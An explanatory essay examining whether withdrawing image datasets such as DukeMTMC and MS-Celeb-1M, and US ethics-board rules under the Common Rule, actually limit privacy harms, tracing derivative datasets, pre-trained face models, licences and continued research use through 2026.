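# Do dataset withdrawals and consent rules work for AI safety and misuse research?

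## How withdrawing a dataset is supposed to work, and what ethics boards review

An image dataset is a collection of pictures, usually labeled, that researchers use to train and test computer-vision programs. Several of the best-known ones include many people who never agreed to be in them. Researchers use some of these datasets for face recognition (deciding whose face an image shows, or whether two images show the same face) and others for person re-identification (matching images of the same person across different cameras, usually by body and clothing). In 2019, after researchers, activists and journalists exposed how these datasets were made, their creators began taking them offline. According to Undark's *Limits to Growth*, about a dozen AI datasets disappeared, including Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, with 10 million images of 100,000 people, and Duke University's DukeMTMC, which came from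 campus camera footage, mostly of students.

Withdrawal means that the creator of a dataset stops distributing it. (Many papers call this "retraction" or "deprecation".) Other people usually have copies, so this does less than it may seem to. A common complaint about withdrawn datasets is the lack of consent. Universities already have ethics boards, committees that review research on people before it starts and ask about consent. Researchers disagree about whether these boards could prevent the problems that withdrawal is meant to fix. The boards also review studies of how AI could harm people, which often need realistic personal data.

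### From one photo to a trained model

Makers of a large image dataset typically start from a list of categories, search the web for matching pictures, and pay people to label them. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photos, set off much of the progress in computer vision after 2012. Its categories came from WordNet, a database of English words, and its labels came from workers on the crowdsourcing service Amazon Mechanical Turk. Once a dataset is labeled, its makers publish it, often on a lab's own website, and everyone who downloads it has a full copy.

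A single photo shows what happens next. In the 2000s a North Carolina woman, whom Undark calls Marie, posted a close-up of a baby's face on Flickr. Google later included it in Open Images, a public dataset of about nine million photos, and Marie found out only when Undark told her. That much happened. The later steps in this list are things that people routinely do with such datasets, with Marie's photo as an illustration:

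- Marie uploads the photo to a public page. She can still delete it.
- Google adds it to Open Images, with labels from a list of 600 categories. If Marie deletes the original now, the copies that other people have downloaded stay where they are.
- A university lab downloads the dataset, keeps it on a server, and shares it through a file-sharing network so that colleagues can get it faster.
- Another lab crops out the faces, adds a guess at each person's age, and publishes the crops under a new name. This is a derivative dataset: one that somebody makes from another by cropping, cleaning, relabelling or merging its contents. Its users may never visit Google's page.
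- A company trains a program on the crops and publishes the program without the pictures. This is a pre-trained model. It holds no photo files, only numbers that training adjusted with the help of Marie's photo and a great many others.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, followed three face and person datasets through nearly 1,000 papers and examined 41 derivatives, including types of pre-trained model. Twenty-one enabled a new application, seven added annotations such as gender, race or "attractiveness", and ten cleaned, aligned or cropped the images. This variety makes a release hard to undo, because there is no systematic way to find all of a dataset's derivatives. The researchers kept finding ones that were missing from their own list.

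Trained models are even harder to withdraw than datasets. Undark describes a 2020 study from the University of Waterloo in which ArcFace, an open-source face recognition program, was modestly better at recognising people in its training data than people outside it. So a model can still be slightly better at recognising a person after every copy of their photo has been deleted. It is also unclear whether a dataset's licence applies to models trained on it. When users asked about selling products built on models trained on non-commercial data, a representative of Keras, a widely used programming framework, replied that such models generally have their own licence and told them to consult a lawyer.

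### Two ways a withdrawal could reduce harm

Peng and colleagues separate two effects that withdrawing a dataset might have. It can stop people from getting the data. It can also signal that nobody should use the data any more, which gives conferences and journals a reason to reject papers that use it.

A withdrawal cuts off access if a researcher who searches afterward cannot find the original dataset, a copy on a file-sharing site, or a derivative dataset containing the same pictures. A stricter test would also count models pre-trained on the pictures, because a model gives many users most of what they wanted the pictures for. Disabling the creator's download link is not enough to meet either standard.

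The signal succeeds if people who could still get the data stop using it, which is harder to measure. Papers that appear in the first months after a withdrawal may report experiments from before it, and a raw count of later papers is weak evidence because the field keeps growing. The best evidence would be a fall in use compared with a similar dataset that stayed online. The signal also has to reach people. If a web page stops loading, later users can't tell whether the creators withdrew the dataset for ethical reasons or the hosting expired. Peng and colleagues recommend that creators state the withdrawal explicitly and make it visible wherever the dataset or its derivatives remain available.

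These aims can conflict. Peng and colleagues quote a critique of ImageNet by the AI researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, who worried that if datasets vanish after shaping systems in everyday use, nobody can study what those systems learned. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, argued similarly that open datasets allow audits and secret ones don't. A written withdrawal notice can make an exception for audit use, which means using the dataset only to examine its faults or effects. Deletion allows no such exception, and a withdrawal that completely cut off access would also end audits.

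### What the Common Rule covers

Ethics review takes place before any harm occurs, whereas withdrawal comes after. Ethics review grew out of medicine. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Helsinki Declaration of 1964 helped establish informed consent, which is agreement to take part after learning what the study does, what its risks are and how to leave. In the United States, an ethics board is called an institutional review board (IRB), and a federal regulation known as the Common Rule (45 CFR 46) sets its duties. Regulators last revised the rule substantially in 2017. A final rule in the Federal Register (2024) made no substantive amendments, and eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's continuously updated online edition, still listed the same sections in June 2026.

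According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It therefore usually doesn't cover a company that pays for its own face dataset. An ethics board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it.

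All of this depends on whether the study has a "human subject". The regulation defines one as a living individual about whom a researcher does either of two things:

- obtains information (or biological samples) through intervention or interaction with the person, and then uses or analyses it; or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

Interaction includes any communication between researcher and subject. Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect not to be watched or recorded. It is also private if a person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to be published, as with a medical record. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows, or could readily find out, whose it is.

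Some research on human subjects is exempt. The most important exemption for datasets covers secondary research, which uses information that already exists for some other reason. Such research needs no consent if the identifiable private information is "publicly available", or if researchers record it so that nobody can readily tell whose it is and do not contact or re-identify the subjects.

Where no exemption applies, the researcher must get informed consent or ask the board to waive it. The board may do so only if it finds that

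- the research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations;
- the researcher could not practicably do the study without the waiver;
- the researcher could not practicably do it with non-identifiable data, if the plan is to use identifiable data;
- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare; and
- the subjects will get further information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

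Finally, section 46.111 tells the board how to weigh risks. Risks to subjects must be reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce. But the regulation tells the board not to count the "possible long-range effects" of using what the study finds out as research risks, and gives effects on public policy as an example. This is lopsided. The value of the knowledge to the world counts in the study's favour, while the damage that the world might do with it does not count against it. Nor does this weighing mention the bystander, a person whom a study affects but who never enrolled in it. (Boards do need a procedure for reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", but that applies once something has gone wrong.)

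### What happens to a scraped photo

Suppose a federally funded lab, rather than Google, had collected Marie's photo. The lab never contacted Marie or the child, so there was no interaction. The photo was on a public page, so it is hard to argue that Marie expected it to stay unpublished. On that reading, there is no human subject and nothing for a board to review. A cautious board might still call a baby's face private information, but then the exemption for publicly available information would apply. Either way, the lab would need neither consent nor a full review.

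The exemption has no condition about how the information became public. Prabhu and Birhane found about 60 images in ImageNet that their volunteers labelled as upskirt shots, voyeuristic beach photos, pornography or exposed private parts. An upskirt photo taken by a stranger fits the regulation's description of private information, because the woman could reasonably expect that nobody was recording. Once somebody has posted the photo on an open website, it is also publicly available, so the exemption, read literally, covers it.

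A face without a name is much less anonymous than it once was. With commercial reverse image search, Prabhu and Birhane could "easily map" people in ImageNet pictures to real identities, including teachers, medical professionals and professors. The Common Rule allows for such changes by requiring agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, in consultation with experts on re-identification. But a broader definition would make little difference here as long as public availability is enough for an exemption.

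Copyright licences don't fill the gap either. Many Flickr photos have a Creative Commons licence, through which the photographer lets others reuse them. As Prabhu and Birhane point out, the licence covers only copyright, and the person in the picture may have had no part in granting it. Creative Commons itself has written that copyright is a poor tool for protecting privacy.

### The dispute over boards and datasets

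Prabhu and Birhane wanted ethics board review to be mandatory for anyone who assembles a large image dataset. They listed six collections, ranging from Open Images, with 9 million pictures, to Google's in-house JFT-300M, with more than 300 million, and put the number of consensual images in each at zero. In the most widely used part of ImageNet, software detected about 101,000 people in some 83,000 images. Birhane (2021) repeated in *Automating Ambiguity* that the images of people in such collections were gathered without consent or board approval. Part of the case for early review is that some problems are easy to fix at that stage. Prabhu and Birhane thought that explicit instructions to ImageNet's labellers could have kept out the worst pictures. Consent is harder to arrange, and they conceded that paying people for their images might limit datasets to those who can afford them and fill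 the collections with pictures of people who need the money.

Their call went against the field's direction. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Genevieve Fried surveyed more than 130 face datasets from a 43-year period and found that researchers largely stopped paying attention to consent as demand for data grew, according to Biometric Update's *Datasets behind face biometrics reveal fields' ethical backslide*. Biometric Update's *Ban public real time face biometrics* reported that in a 2020 *Nature* survey, 193 of 480 respondents said face recognition researchers should get specific informed consent from the people pictured, while others thought respecting the image's licence was enough.

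Peng and colleagues replied that ethics boards are "an imperfect fit". They granted that boards may know more about ethics than a conference's programme committee and can prevent a dataset from being created. But they objected that the definition of human-subjects research excludes many of the datasets that caused concern and, more seriously, that boards may not consider downstream harms. They advised researchers not to take a board's approval as proof that a project is ethical, and preferred to spread responsibility among dataset creators, conferences and users.

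The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Prabhu and Birhane were asking for a new duty, while Peng and colleagues were describing boards under the existing rules, "unless and until the situation changes". Peng and colleagues are right that compulsory review alone would do little under those rules, because a board would find that the exemption applies and send the file back. But they may read the long-range clause, which concerns the effects of applying knowledge, somewhat too strongly. If a lab hands out identifiable pictures of its subjects, the resulting loss of privacy is arguably a direct risk of the research, and boards must separately check privacy and confidentiality under section 46.111. So a board with jurisdiction could probably object to the release of a face dataset for the sake of the people in it, but it would have a much weaker basis for objecting that the dataset will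 improve police surveillance of everybody else.

### Why misuse research wants real people

Misuse research tests whether a technology can hurt people. For instance, it may test whether the technology can write persuasive messages or phishing emails, which are fraudulent messages that trick the reader into giving something away. It may also test deanonymization, which means linking a pseudonymous account or record to a real person or to that person's other accounts. Misuse research is often dual-use, meaning that its methods or results can be used both to protect people and to harm them.

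Prabhu and Birhane's face search shows why synthetic data, which a program generates to stand in for records or images of real people, is not always a substitute. A synthetic face has no real person behind it to identify. The finding was alarming because the women in the pictures were real, and a blackmailer could run the same search. The two researchers alerted the datasets' curators and withheld further details. Under the Common Rule, a similar study in a federally funded lab could not use the exemption that forbids re-identification, but it might well qualify for the one for publicly available information. A board could object that the link between a face and a name was not public until the researchers made it, and the rule's text doesn't settle whether that objection holds.

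Ethics boards review persuasion and phishing tests much more strictly, because sending someone a message counts as interaction. Harmless behavioural experiments on adults are exempt if the participants agree in advance, but if the study deceives them, they must also have agreed to be misled. Warning people about a fake email would undermine a test of whether such emails work, so researchers have to seek a waiver of consent instead, which depends on whether the study poses minimal risk. A researcher can argue that one more phishing email adds nothing unusual, because people already receive them in daily life. A board may reply that everyday phishing emails don't come from a university that has compiled a file on the recipient.

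## DukeMTMC: surveillance footage of students, withdrawn in 2019

Unlike the scraped photo collections, DukeMTMC was reviewed by an ethics board. MTMC stands for multi-target, multi-camera tracking, which means following many people at once through a network of cameras. Carlo Tomasi, a computer scientist at Duke University in North Carolina, made the dataset with colleagues at Duke and an Italian university. They published it in September 2016 with more than 2 million video frames of roughly 2,000 people, and anyone could download it.

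### What the board approved and what the lab did

On a single day in March 2014, the researchers recorded 85 minutes of video from each of eight cameras, according to *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) in The Chronicle, Duke's student newspaper. They picked a time when students would be walking between classes. The cameras covered the area around the university chapel, including the steps and the entrance to the Divinity School. After the story came out, people who had been on campus that spring asked how to check whether they were in the footage. In *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019), The Chronicle's reporters answered that they didn't know of a way. The lab hadn't needed names, so a list of the people filmed may never have existed.

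Michael Schoenfeld, a Duke vice president, told the Chronicle that the board had approved a plan to film in a "defined indoor space" and give the data to other researchers only on request. Instead, Tomasi's group filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. The dataset's Creative Commons licence let anyone share and adapt it for non-commercial purposes without asking the lab.

Tomasi admitted both breaches in a letter to the newspaper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). He wrote that he had thought he was following the board's guidelines, that the board was not to blame because he had failed to consult it "at critical junctures", and that he apologised to everyone the cameras had recorded. As the board had directed, the lab had put up posters at every entrance to the filming area, describing the research and giving an email address and a phone number for anyone who wanted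 their data erased, but nobody asked for this. Notice with a chance to opt out is weaker than informed consent, and the lack of requests is weak evidence that people didn't object, since some passers-by may not have seen the posters. The lab could also fully erase someone's data only while it held all the copies.

The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the study, so the Common Rule covered it. One of Peng and colleagues' complaints about ethics boards, that much dataset work falls outside their remit, therefore doesn't apply here. The board also set a condition that would have slowed the spread of the data. Even if many labs had requested and received the footage, Duke would have had a list of them. As it was, Schoenfeld said the university had "no way of knowing" what people who downloaded the data did with it. The weak point was checking what happened after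 approval, since the board seems to have discovered the breach only when media reports prompted it to investigate, five years after the filming.

Filming outdoors broke the approved plan, but it might also have made it easier to argue that the study needed no approval. Schoenfeld told the Chronicle that outdoor areas of the campus are public spaces, where anyone may end up in a photo. If so, the footage may not count as private information under the Common Rule. I think the other breach, the unrestricted release, did more damage because it meant Duke could no longer control the footage.

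### The investigation and the removal

The reports that prompted the board came from Megapixels and the Financial Times. Megapixels, a project run by the researcher Adam Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace, traced who was using face and person datasets. The Financial Times mainly investigated Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, but also named Duke's data as one of the most popular training sets for recognising pedestrians.

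Harvey and LaPlace looked up papers that cited DukeMTMC, checked that the authors had used it, and recorded where they worked. Chinese institutions accounted for 143 of the verified citations, or 47.8%, and American ones for 57. *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) lists users including the Chinese companies SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and CloudWalk, two Chinese military academies, Microsoft, IBM and the US Department of Homeland Security. Several of the Chinese companies had supplied police with face recognition software, and the New York Times had reported in April 2019 on China's use of such technology to track the Uyghur minority. The citations show that company researchers tested methods on the footage, but not that those methods were used in police systems.

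Tomasi objected in his letter that he had never worked on face recognition and had no interest in who the people were. His objection answers some of the coverage, but not Harvey's main point that surveillance research was close to the dataset's purpose. Peng and colleagues note that the article introducing the dataset named "sports, security, or surveillance" as applications. A 2017 follow-up by the dataset's creators also mentioned surveillance.

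Sources disagree about when the dataset went offline. The most reliable date is 25 April 2019, which Schoenfeld gave the Chronicle while speaking for the university that took the site down. Harvey's page has an update dated May 2019, and a Princeton blog post gives June. These later dates probably reflect when people heard about the removal. The Chronicle's article and Tomasi's apology both appeared in June.

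A notice on the website would have prevented the confusion, but the address stopped working without one. The explanation appeared in a student newspaper, which a re-identification researcher in another country had little reason to read. Neither Duke nor Tomasi asked people to stop using the data. Peng and colleagues found three Reddit posts from people looking for a copy. One was from a student whose thesis depended on the dataset and who knew only that it had become unavailable. Another was from someone who knew about the privacy investigation and still asked for a download link or an alternative.

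### How Peng and colleagues counted later use

Peng and colleagues started from 54 face and person datasets with at least 100 citations each. They chose DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M because these were the most cited ones that their creators had withdrawn, and added an older face dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild. For DukeMTMC, they worked as follows:

1. They used Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, to list the papers citing the article that introduced the dataset.
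2. They converted the available papers to text, pulled out passages with relevant keywords, and read them to find derivative datasets.
3. They added the papers that cited the most popular derivatives, keeping derivatives with at least 100 citations. By December 2020 this gave them 1,393 papers.
4. They drew a sample of about 20%, spread across publication years, which came to 275 papers. Kenny Peng, the first author, read these and recorded which dataset each one used, if any.

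The papers had to be read by hand because citations don't reliably show which datasets a paper used. Many papers cite a dataset's article for its ideas without using the data. Others use a derivative but cite only the original. Of 142 sampled papers that used DukeMTMC-ReID, the most popular derivative, 29 did this. Some call the data "DukeMTMC" but give image counts that exactly match DukeMTMC-ReID.

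The counts are lower bounds because Semantic Scholar doesn't index every paper, the list of derivatives was incomplete, and companies and governments can use a dataset without publishing anything. When the researchers rebuilt the collection in August 2021, they found that the first version had missed about 3% of the 2020 papers, so late indexing was a small problem. The number of missing derivatives and unpublished uses is harder to estimate.

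### The results for 2020

In the sample, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC or a derivative 73 times, but they used the original dataset only once. They used DukeMTMC-ReID 63 times, a version for video re-identification five times, and four other derivatives once each. The sample was about a fifth of the collection, so the full number of such uses is probably around 365.

DukeMTMC-ReID consists of still images of individual people, cropped from the video. Its maker could reuse the original's annotations, so as far as Peng and colleagues could tell, a program could do all the cropping. They found no remaining copy of the full video, so the withdrawal did make two million frames of people walking around a campus hard to get. But most researchers wanted the crops, which remained available. Occluded-Duke, a derivative used to test whether programs can recognise partly hidden people, could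 no longer be downloaded, but a script for rebuilding it from DukeMTMC-ReID was still available.

Researchers who published work using DukeMTMC in 2020 didn't necessarily ignore the withdrawal. Peng and colleagues point out that some may have started before April 2019 and never heard about it, or that their papers may already have been under review. They still thought it clear that the withdrawal hadn't had the hoped-for effect. This seems right about access, but the 2020 figure is weaker evidence about whether the withdrawal worked as a signal, because there is no comparison with a similar dataset that stayed online.

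An earlier figure from the same group often appears alongside this one. *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, a blog post by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, reported at least 135 papers that used the Duke data after its removal, at least 116 of them through derivatives. The post dated the removal to June 2019, so its count starts then and misses the first weeks after the real date. The count ends no later than October 2020, when Biometric Update's *research ethics in machine vision need some attention* reported it. That article gives both May and June as the month of removal. The 135 papers and the 73 uses come from overlapping periods, so they shouldn't be added together.

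Nobody seems to have published a similar count for any year after 2020. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) comes closest. It reports a search of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the names of withdrawn datasets, including DukeMTMC. The search found only repositories for cleaning datasets, and no machine-learning system that used a withdrawn dataset. This is weak evidence that use had stopped, because a search by name misses any project that doesn't name its training data, and it doesn't count papers.

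### Papers from 2025 and 2026

Individual papers show that researchers still use the dataset, but not how common this is. Several describe the Duke data without mentioning the withdrawal. *Learning Informative Attention Weights for Person Re-Identification* (2025) uses DukeMTMC-reID as one of three "public" benchmarks. *SCING* (2025) uses it with two derivatives, Occluded-Duke and P-DukeMTMC. It is one of two test sets in *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (September 2026) and one of three in *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Zhou and Chen, November 2026). The last two papers call their test sets "widely used".

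*Person Re-ID in 2025* (Balasubramanian, 2026) compares 11 models on nine datasets, including DukeMTMC-reID, and never mentions the withdrawal. It cites DukeMTMC4ReID, a different derivative, as the source of the data, but the numbers of images and people match DukeMTMC-reID. Anyone counting a dataset's uses by citations would assign this paper to the wrong dataset, a problem Peng and colleagues also ran into.

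Two other papers touch on the subject without explaining it. *AIDA-ReID* (2026) says it uses the Duke data "strictly for academic research". That would address concerns about commercial use, but the people in the footage hadn't agreed to academic distribution either. *From Calibration to Refinement* (2026) says that the dataset "is not public" and that it is used only for evaluation, which doesn't tell readers that Duke took it down, or why.

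A few papers do mention the withdrawal. *A Review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (Asperti, Fiorilla and colleagues, 2025) states that Duke withdrew the dataset and that some work still uses it. The review also compares methods by their scores on the dataset. *A Dual-stage Prompt-driven Privacy-preserving Paradigm for Person Re-Identification* (2025) uses the withdrawal as part of its argument for training on synthetic images instead.

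Of the papers that still use the data, *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) is the most careful. It tests its method on six datasets, three of them from Duke. It notes that the creators abandoned the Duke data over privacy concerns, and it commits, on ethical and legal grounds, to withholding the related processing code and trained model weights. This keeps one more pre-trained model out of circulation and makes the derivatives a little harder to use. But the paper still uses the footage for training and reports the scores, which are harder for others to check without the code.

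Whether a researcher learns of the withdrawal depends partly on where they look. An archived catalogue entry, Papers With Code 2's *DukeMTMC-reID*, includes a note about the withdrawal. There is no such note in Academic Torrents' entry, *Duke MTMC Dataset*, where the cropped images can be downloaded as a 162-megabyte file.

### Is comparability a good reason to continue?

Researchers usually keep using the Duke data so that they can compare their results with earlier work. *ALADIN* (2026) uses it, along with two other benchmarks, "for a fair comparison". In a re-identification test, a program gets a picture of a person and ranks a gallery of other pictures by similarity. One common score is how often the top picture shows the same person. Some galleries are much harder than others, so scores on different datasets can't be compared.

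How much this matters depends on the task, and the results in *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning* give a rough idea. For ordinary re-identification, the paper compares its method with 20 earlier ones. All 20 have scores on Market-1501, a benchmark with no connection to Duke, and 18 have scores on DukeMTMC-reID. Dropping DukeMTMC-reID would remove a second test, but every earlier method would still be in the comparison. For re-identifying partly hidden people, researchers would lose quite a lot by dropping Occluded-Duke. Of 23 earlier methods, 22 have scores on it, while only 13 have scores on the alternative, Occluded-reID, which has just 2,000 images of 200 people.

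They could recover some of it by running the older methods on other data. The same authors did this for three earlier methods whose code was public, although they did it on P-DukeMTMC. This takes time and computing power, and it doesn't work for methods without usable code. The comparability argument is also somewhat circular, since each new paper with a Duke score gives the next group another reason to report one. A single group that stops may have trouble with reviewers who expect the usual table, but each group would lose much less if everyone stopped. Conferences are in a better position to bring that about, and two have taken up the question. NeurIPS did so in the ethics review of a 2020 paper that used this data, and the computer-vision conference CVPR did so through a rule for authors.

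*What really matters for person re-identification?* (2025), a study of which visible attributes help a program recognise someone, gives a different reason. It states that Market-1501 and DukeMTMC are the only benchmarks with usable attribute labels. The experiment couldn't be done without those labels, so the issue isn't comparison with old results. Somebody could label another dataset, but they would have to pay for work that has already been done on the Duke images.

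Other groups work without Duke's data. *ANFI* (2026) reports results on five other benchmarks and *Confidence-Guided Pseudo-Label Refinement for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Person Re-Identification* (2026) on three. This may not be much better for the people in the pictures, because both papers use Market-1501, which, according to Balasubramanian, comes from six cameras on the Tsinghua University campus.

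## MS-Celeb-1M: ten million scraped faces and the models trained on them

Most researchers who kept using Duke's footage after its withdrawal used one set of cropped stills. MS-Celeb-1M spread in more ways, because people also trained face recognition models on it and gave the models away. Microsoft researchers released it in 2016 as a dataset of about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people. Microsoft suggested it would help with image captioning and news video analysis, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's AI-powering database of celebrity faces has been taken down*.

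### Who counted as a celebrity

Adam Harvey of the Megapixels project explains in *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021) that Microsoft released the images and a list of exactly one million names. About 100,000 of the names came with images. Microsoft wanted programs to eventually recognise the other 900,000 people too, using whatever pictures of them researchers could find on the web.

Most of the people with images were American and British actors. But when Harvey searched the linked Wikipedia biographies for the word "journalist", he found 798 people with 69,219 images in total. The artist Ai Weiwei had 220 images and the security expert Bruce Schneier had 107. Press coverage sometimes confused the people pictured with those only named. A Financial Times article, reprinted by BusinessDay, counted the author Shoshana Zuboff and the former US trade commissioner Julie Brill among those in the dataset.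 According to Harvey's table, Microsoft distributed their names but no images of them.

Researchers at a joint lab of the Chinese company SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong used the list as search terms and collected about 7 million images of another 285,000 people who had been on it only by name. Microsoft had never held those images, so it couldn't withdraw them.

Microsoft didn't ask the people pictured for consent, and those the Financial Times contacted hadn't known they were in the dataset. One of them, the technology writer Adam Greenfield, said he was "in no sense a public person".

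Microsoft's licence limited the data to non-commercial research. It also barred users from redistributing the dataset or anything derived from it, which made it stricter than Duke's licence. Researchers at companies used the data too. The Financial Times identified IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii from citations in papers. This doesn't prove that they broke the licence, because a company lab can do research that it doesn't sell, but commercial and non-commercial research are hard to tell apart. Microsoft ran contests on the data, and its *MS-Celeb-1M*, a web page about the challenge, lists entrants from universities and research institutes. Companies also entered, including the Beijing firm OrionStar, which won in 2017 and advertised its result in a press release.

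### "The research challenge is over"

Microsoft closed the dataset's website after the Financial Times reported in April 2019 on the companies using it. Sources give dates from April to June for the closure. Microsoft told the newspaper that the site was "intended for academic purposes" and that the employee who ran it had left (also printed in Fortune, 2019). The company added that it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over".

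Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, suspected that Microsoft's lawyers were worried about European data protection law, which restricts the use of faces to identify people. He was guessing, and Microsoft said it wasn't aware of any such implications. But the timing suggests that the criticism mattered. Peng and colleagues point out that Microsoft removed the dataset within days of a critical report, and that the end of a contest isn't a common reason to take down a dataset.

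Microsoft's explanation also gave other researchers no reason to stop. In October 2019, Imperial College London and InsightFace, an open-source face recognition project, held a new contest with a 25-gigabyte download of faces cropped from MS-Celeb-1M. The companies Huawei and DeepGlint provided the prize money. The following month, Microsoft's own researchers posted a paper in which they used the "publicly available" dataset to train a program that classifies facial movements. They also put a smaller version of the data on GitHub. They may have started the work before the withdrawal, but they published it months afterwards, so either they didn't see the withdrawal as an ethical signal or they ignored it.

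Other people kept copies online. By 10 June 2019 the files were on Academic Torrents, where users had downloaded them 44 times, and people in at least nine countries were sharing them. One Reddit user complained that this version wasn't the original, because somebody had already cropped or aligned the faces. That matters little for training a face recognition model, since developers normally do the same thing first.

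### From the original to cleaned copies

The original dataset has many labelling errors: some pictures filed under a person's name show somebody else. Several groups therefore published cleaned versions. Dulhanty and Wong (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, describe how the organisers of the October 2019 contest prepared theirs, which goes by the name MS1M-RetinaFace:

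1. A program found the face in each picture and marked five points on it.
2. It used those points to straighten and resize the face, then cut out a square of 112 by 112 pixels.
3. An existing ArcFace model compared the faces filed under each name and removed the ones that didn't match the rest.
4. Human annotators removed remaining pictures with the wrong name.

The cleaning left 5,179,510 images of 93,431 people. It removed about half the images but kept more than nine-tenths of the people, so it made the data more useful but did little for anyone's privacy. Developers commonly train ArcFace on MS-Celeb-1M, so a model trained on the dataset probably helped clean this later version.

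The most widely used cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M is MS1MV2, with 5.8 million images of about 85,000 people. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists the original as no longer available from its creators, but MS1MV2 as still available from the people who made it.

Another derivative dataset, Racial Faces in the Wild, is meant for comparing how well programs recognise people of different races. Its makers uploaded MS-Celeb-1M faces to a Megvii service that estimated each person's race, and they sorted 12,000 people into four groups. This may have helped researchers find bias, but it also gave the people in the pictures racial labels they hadn't chosen and sent their faces to a surveillance company.

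Researchers also merge face datasets to include more people. Glint360K, for example, has 17 million images of 360,000 people. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside MS1MV2 but describes Glint360K's images only as public web imagery, which doesn't establish whether they include MS-Celeb-1M faces. The paper's own collection pools both datasets with two others, so it does draw on MS-Celeb-1M faces through MS1MV2.

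### From images to models to products

An ArcFace model turns a picture of a face into a list of 512 numbers. Training adjusts the model so that two photos of the same person produce similar lists and photos of different people produce different ones. The trained model can also do this for people who weren't in its training data. A developer can therefore use it to compare any two faces without a copy of MS-Celeb-1M, and the model still works after the images are deleted.

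Peng and colleagues found six types of model that people commonly trained on the dataset, and 21 GitHub repositories that had offered them, 20 of which still did when the researchers checked. Only three of the 21 kept the restriction to non-commercial use. Nine had standard open-source licences that allow commercial use, and nine had no licence. (The study's main text gives a figure of 18 repositories with "commercial licenses", apparently by combining these two groups.) Developers don't normally have permission to reuse a work that has no licence, but they also can't learn from a missing licence that Microsoft had limited the training data to research.

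Derivative datasets kept the restriction more often. Four of the seven that Peng and colleagues checked for MS-Celeb-1M had a non-commercial clause, as did all four for DukeMTMC. The difference may come partly from how the two licences dealt with derivatives. Duke's licence required people who adapted the data to pass on the same terms. Microsoft's banned them from sharing adapted versions, so it offered no standard terms for those who did so anyway. The licence also disappeared when Microsoft took down the website, and Peng and colleagues could find it only in a web archive. In this respect the withdrawal may have made things slightly worse, because people could easily find copies of the faces but not the rules for using them.

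The licence may not cover trained models, as the reply from Keras suggested. When a developer asked about ImageNet, a representative of PyTorch, another programming framework, said a model might be "derivative enough to be ok for commercial use" but declined to give an official answer.

The evidence linking MS-Celeb-1M to products is much weaker. The lists of companies that used the dataset come from research papers and contests, which don't show what the companies went on to sell. Harvey notes that Huawei used the dataset in a 2018 paper, and that documents found in 2021 describe a system by Huawei and Neusoft for tracking foreign journalists in China. This is worrying because the dataset includes many journalists, but it doesn't show that the system contains a model trained on their faces.

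Still, the lack of a confirmed product is weak evidence that none exists. Anyone could download a model from one of the nine repositories with open-source licences and build it into a product without mentioning the training data. It seems likely that some companies did, though nobody has a good estimate of how many. A regulator who wanted to order these companies to delete their models would have trouble identifying them.

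### What researchers used in 2020

For MS-Celeb-1M, Peng and colleagues read 276 papers from a collection of 1,404, about a fifth, as they had for DukeMTMC. They counted 54 uses in papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawal:

| What the paper used | Uses in 2020 | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | |
| Derivative dataset | 17 | MS1MV2 (8 uses) |
| Pre-trained model | 26 | ArcFace (13 uses) |

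Scaling this up to the whole collection gives about 270 uses. The true number is probably higher, because when the researchers rebuilt the collection in August 2021, about 8% of the relevant 2020 papers they found were missing from the original. Models are also especially hard to trace because many versions have no paper of their own to cite.

The original dataset accounted for a fifth of the uses, compared with one in 73 for DukeMTMC, probably because complete copies of MS-Celeb-1M stayed online while complete copies of the Duke video apparently didn't. But tracking down every copy of the images, including the derivative datasets, would have directly affected only 28 of the 54 uses, because the other 26 required only a model that somebody had already trained.

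As with the Duke data, these figures say more about access than about whether researchers respected the withdrawal.

### Why two searches of GitHub gave different answers

The 21 repositories are consistent with *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, a 2023 study that found machine-learning systems using withdrawn datasets. Its first search, on GitHub, missed them. The researchers then searched Google for each dataset's name together with the word "GitHub" and found four systems that used MS-Celeb-1M, eight that used MegaFace, and two that used DukeMTMC. They also examined popular computer-vision projects on GitHub. Of the 116 that stated which datasets they used, six used a withdrawn one.

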